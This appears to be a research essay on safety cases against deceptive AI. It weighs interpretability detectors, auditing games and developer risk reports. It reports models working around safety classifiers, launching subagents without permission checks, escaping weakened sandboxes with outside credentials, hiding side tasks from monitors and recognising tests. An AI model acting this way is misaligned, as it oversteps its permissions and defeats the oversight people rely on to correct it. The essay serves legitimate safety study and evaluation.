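The detector results support the first premise, and evidence about the system's limits supports the second. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model probably had no dangerous coherent goals and that its ability to deceive did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence".

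Interpretability can contribute to either premise. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes exploratory interpretability in its evidence that the model could not undermine the company's assessment. Other evidence includes the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, experiments with model organisms, and tests of whether the model can hide messages in ordinary text.

To see how much depends on the second premise, suppose again that the chance of deception is 5% before testing. A deceptive system gets past both detectors 2% of the time if it can't hide, as in the earlier example of whole models, and every time if it can. Honest systems always pass after review.

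| Chance that a deceptive system could hide | Chance of deception after clean results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

In the second row, replacing the detectors with perfect ones would lower the chance of deception only from 0.6% to 0.5%, because a system that could hide would still get past them. A developer in that position would learn more from testing how well the system can hide than from adding another detector. The new detector would also rely on the assumption that the system can't hide, and this shared assumption limits what it can add, as with the two legs of an engineering argument.

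Most AI safety cases state their conclusions in words, and the example shows why. The 5%, the 2% and the chance that a deceptive system could hide are all guesses, so a single figure calculated from them would look more reliable than it is. Developers could still publish a range, which would show readers which guess matters most.

### Testing the whole audit

Researchers can test whether auditors would notice a dangerous system by giving them one to examine. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such an experiment, called an auditing game. They trained a model on documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model learned a general objective of giving answers that reward models rate highly, and it also exploited other mistakes described in the documents, which it had never been rewarded for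 exploiting. The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined had the same kind of objective.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying without knowing what the objective was. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

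The auditing game comes closer than a detector benchmark to what a safety case needs because it tests people and tools together. A weak signal from one tool can lead an auditor to try another, which a count of flags doesn't capture. But the game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams also had the training data. To separate the effect of interpretability from that of data access, researchers would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

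The result is also a very uncertain estimate of an audit's sensitivity. Even if each team had examined a different model, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of how well audits would detect other hidden objectives. The game included no model without a hidden objective, so we can't use it to estimate how often teams would falsely report one.

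A more secretive model might be harder to audit with some methods but not others. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether training a model to keep secrets, as Marks and colleagues did, makes white-box methods more effective. If it does, black-box and white-box methods would complement each other more on models that hide things well, which are the models where developers most need a second method.

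### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish their conclusions about real systems mainly in system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests, and in longer risk reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, relying on the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

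*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first assessment of sabotage risk, found the risk very low but not fully negligible. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept the rating at very low, though it judged the risk higher than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which had a rating of very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties.

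Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If the audit of Fable 5 missed a form of deception, the same audit would probably miss it in Opus 5, so a second clean result would add little evidence about either model.

The change from very low to low came in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic attributed it to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. It made the change even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 on the automated behavioural audit, though slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic therefore gave more weight to the incidents than to the audit. That seems right, because an unexpected incident is evidence about how much the audits miss as well as about the model.

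The same card reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It did find the model working around safety classifiers or launching subagents without permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To put an upper bound on the rate of strategic deception, a reader would need the number of completions monitored and the share of such deception that the monitoring catches. If Anthropic had monitored a million completions and the monitoring caught 5% of strategic deception, the bound would be 0.006% of completions. The large sample would make up for the low sensitivity, but only if the monitoring has some chance of catching each kind of deception that matters.

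Anthropic also reports reasons to doubt that assumption. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It counts against the second premise of the argument above.

### Combining arguments in words

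The August report shows most clearly how a developer combines several kinds of evidence. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs that the company would notice. It then argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four arguments support this second claim:

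| Argument | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Whether the last row follows depends on how much evidence the arguments share. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four arguments rest on independent evidence and start from even odds, multiplying the odds gives 0.2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, averaging the log-odds gives 18%. The first figure is very unlikely by most standards, but the second is above the 10% assumed for "unlikely".

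The truth is probably in between. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models are reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment, so both depend on the claim about covert capabilities. The argument about training is partly independent, because researchers can examine what the training rewarded without relying on the model to reveal anything. The claims include no estimate of the overlap between them, and because they are stated in words rather than numbers, readers can't easily see how much it matters.

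Anthropic says the report's limitations include that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and more widespread awareness of being tested, than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude. Such a review might find faulty reasoning, but it can't be an independent check on whether Claude is deceptive, because a deceptive model would have a reason to approve the report.

Outside reviewers are a better check. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent one by METR with the 2025 pilot report, so readers could see where the reviewers disagreed. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of the company's later risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. This is less reassuring than plain agreement. If METR used much of the same evidence, its agreement about the risk doesn't make up for a weakness in the method.

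The same question remains open for Anthropic's newest model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic again assessed the risk as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability. Anthropic also tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment), and most of the tasks required it to escape. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

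Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. In cheema's figures, Mythos 5.1 treated the situation as a test in 35% of audit transcripts, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 43%. Even if neither model ever broke the rules in such cases, this increase would have lowered the rule-breaking rate only from 21% to about 18%. The calculation is rough because the two measurements come from different tests and Mythos 5.2 may recognise a weakened sandbox more easily than an ordinary audit scenario.

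thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but describes these assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. The criticism is fair, but a formula wouldn't remove the judgement. It would move it into the inputs, where critics could at least dispute each one separately. A more useful demand is the one thezvi makes about biological risk, that a developer state in advance what result would have changed the rating.

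Choosing the scope of an assessment also requires judgement. OpenAI's frontier governance framework covers models the company has deployed externally, and includes internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. For deception, internal use deserves at least as much attention as external use, since a model that helps to build or test its successors may have more opportunities to deceive there than in chats with customers.

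### Is interpretability worth adding?

Most of this evidence comes from behaviour, and researchers disagree about how much interpretability adds to it. Nanda, whose argument for a portfolio of defences appeared at the start of this report, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He changed his mind partly because it is so hard to prove that a network has no mechanism for deception. A researcher who finds none may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of the network would be enough. Networks also store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, and the tools that separate these patterns make errors.

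One response is to run only the part of the network that researchers understand, so that any undiscovered mechanism for deception stops operating. But this simplified copy can still contain information that the researchers haven't understood, for instance in the exact strength of each activation.

Nanda concludes that developers should try to improve their chances of catching a misaligned system, and make deception harder and riskier for it, without expecting near-certainty. His tentative standard is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In a simplified example where each tool catches 80% of dangerous systems and the tools' misses are independent, it would take five tools to meet that standard. But if 0.1% of dangerous systems could get past every tool, adding more tools could never raise the chance above 99.9%. A portfolio of tools can therefore be well worth having without being highly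 reliable.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost all the goals of interpretability, particularly detecting deception, are probably easier to achieve without it. If a company announced that it had found deception in a model, the essay predicts that ordinary prompting would have contributed most to the finding. It recommends simpler methods, such as checking a model's answers for consistency and monitoring prerequisites of deception like situational awareness and long-term goals.

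The essay's most important objection is that danger doesn't lie in individual features. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises weapons in order to report them. Detecting human modelling has the same problem, since teachers and con artists both model people. The essay also cites Hubinger's point that a deceptive system need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a system that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for that either. A detector would then correctly find nothing, but the developer might take the result as evidence of how the system would behave in situations it hasn't yet considered.

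An interpretability tool that provides some information can still make the assessment worse by creating false confidence. If a clean result is weak evidence but the developer treats it as strong, they may skip a behavioural test that would have found the problem.

The experiments described earlier support each side in different settings. As the sceptics would expect, EleutherAI gained far more from better prompting of a text-only judge than from internal signals. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe clearly beat a text monitor at catching AI agents' hidden side tasks. The difference may depend on whether the text reveals the deception, since a judge reading a harmless-looking step in a long computing task may have nothing to check it against.

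Simple questioning may also work less well on commercial models than on model organisms. Companies train their models heavily to sound friendly and trustworthy, which could teach a model to give reassuring answers about itself whether or not they are true. Training usually puts less direct pressure on a model's activations, so they may remain informative for longer. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would remove one of the best simple methods. Both arguments suggest that interpretability could become more valuable as the alternatives get worse, though neither shows that it will work on such models.

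A developer could settle the question for a particular system by running the audit with and without the tool on models with planted flaws. The UK AI Security Institute says in its agenda that it knew of no earlier work on two closely related questions: whether several detectors together can outperform a single probe, and whether reading activations during a deliberate interrogation would combine the strengths of white-box and black-box methods.

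The agenda also describes a problem with pairing lie detection and human-model detection. A probe that seems to read what the model believes may instead read what the model thinks the user believes. These beliefs match in most honest conversations, so ordinary training examples wouldn't reveal the error. If a developer paired such a probe with a human-model detector, both would measure what the model thinks the user believes, leaving the developer with no measure of the model's own beliefs.
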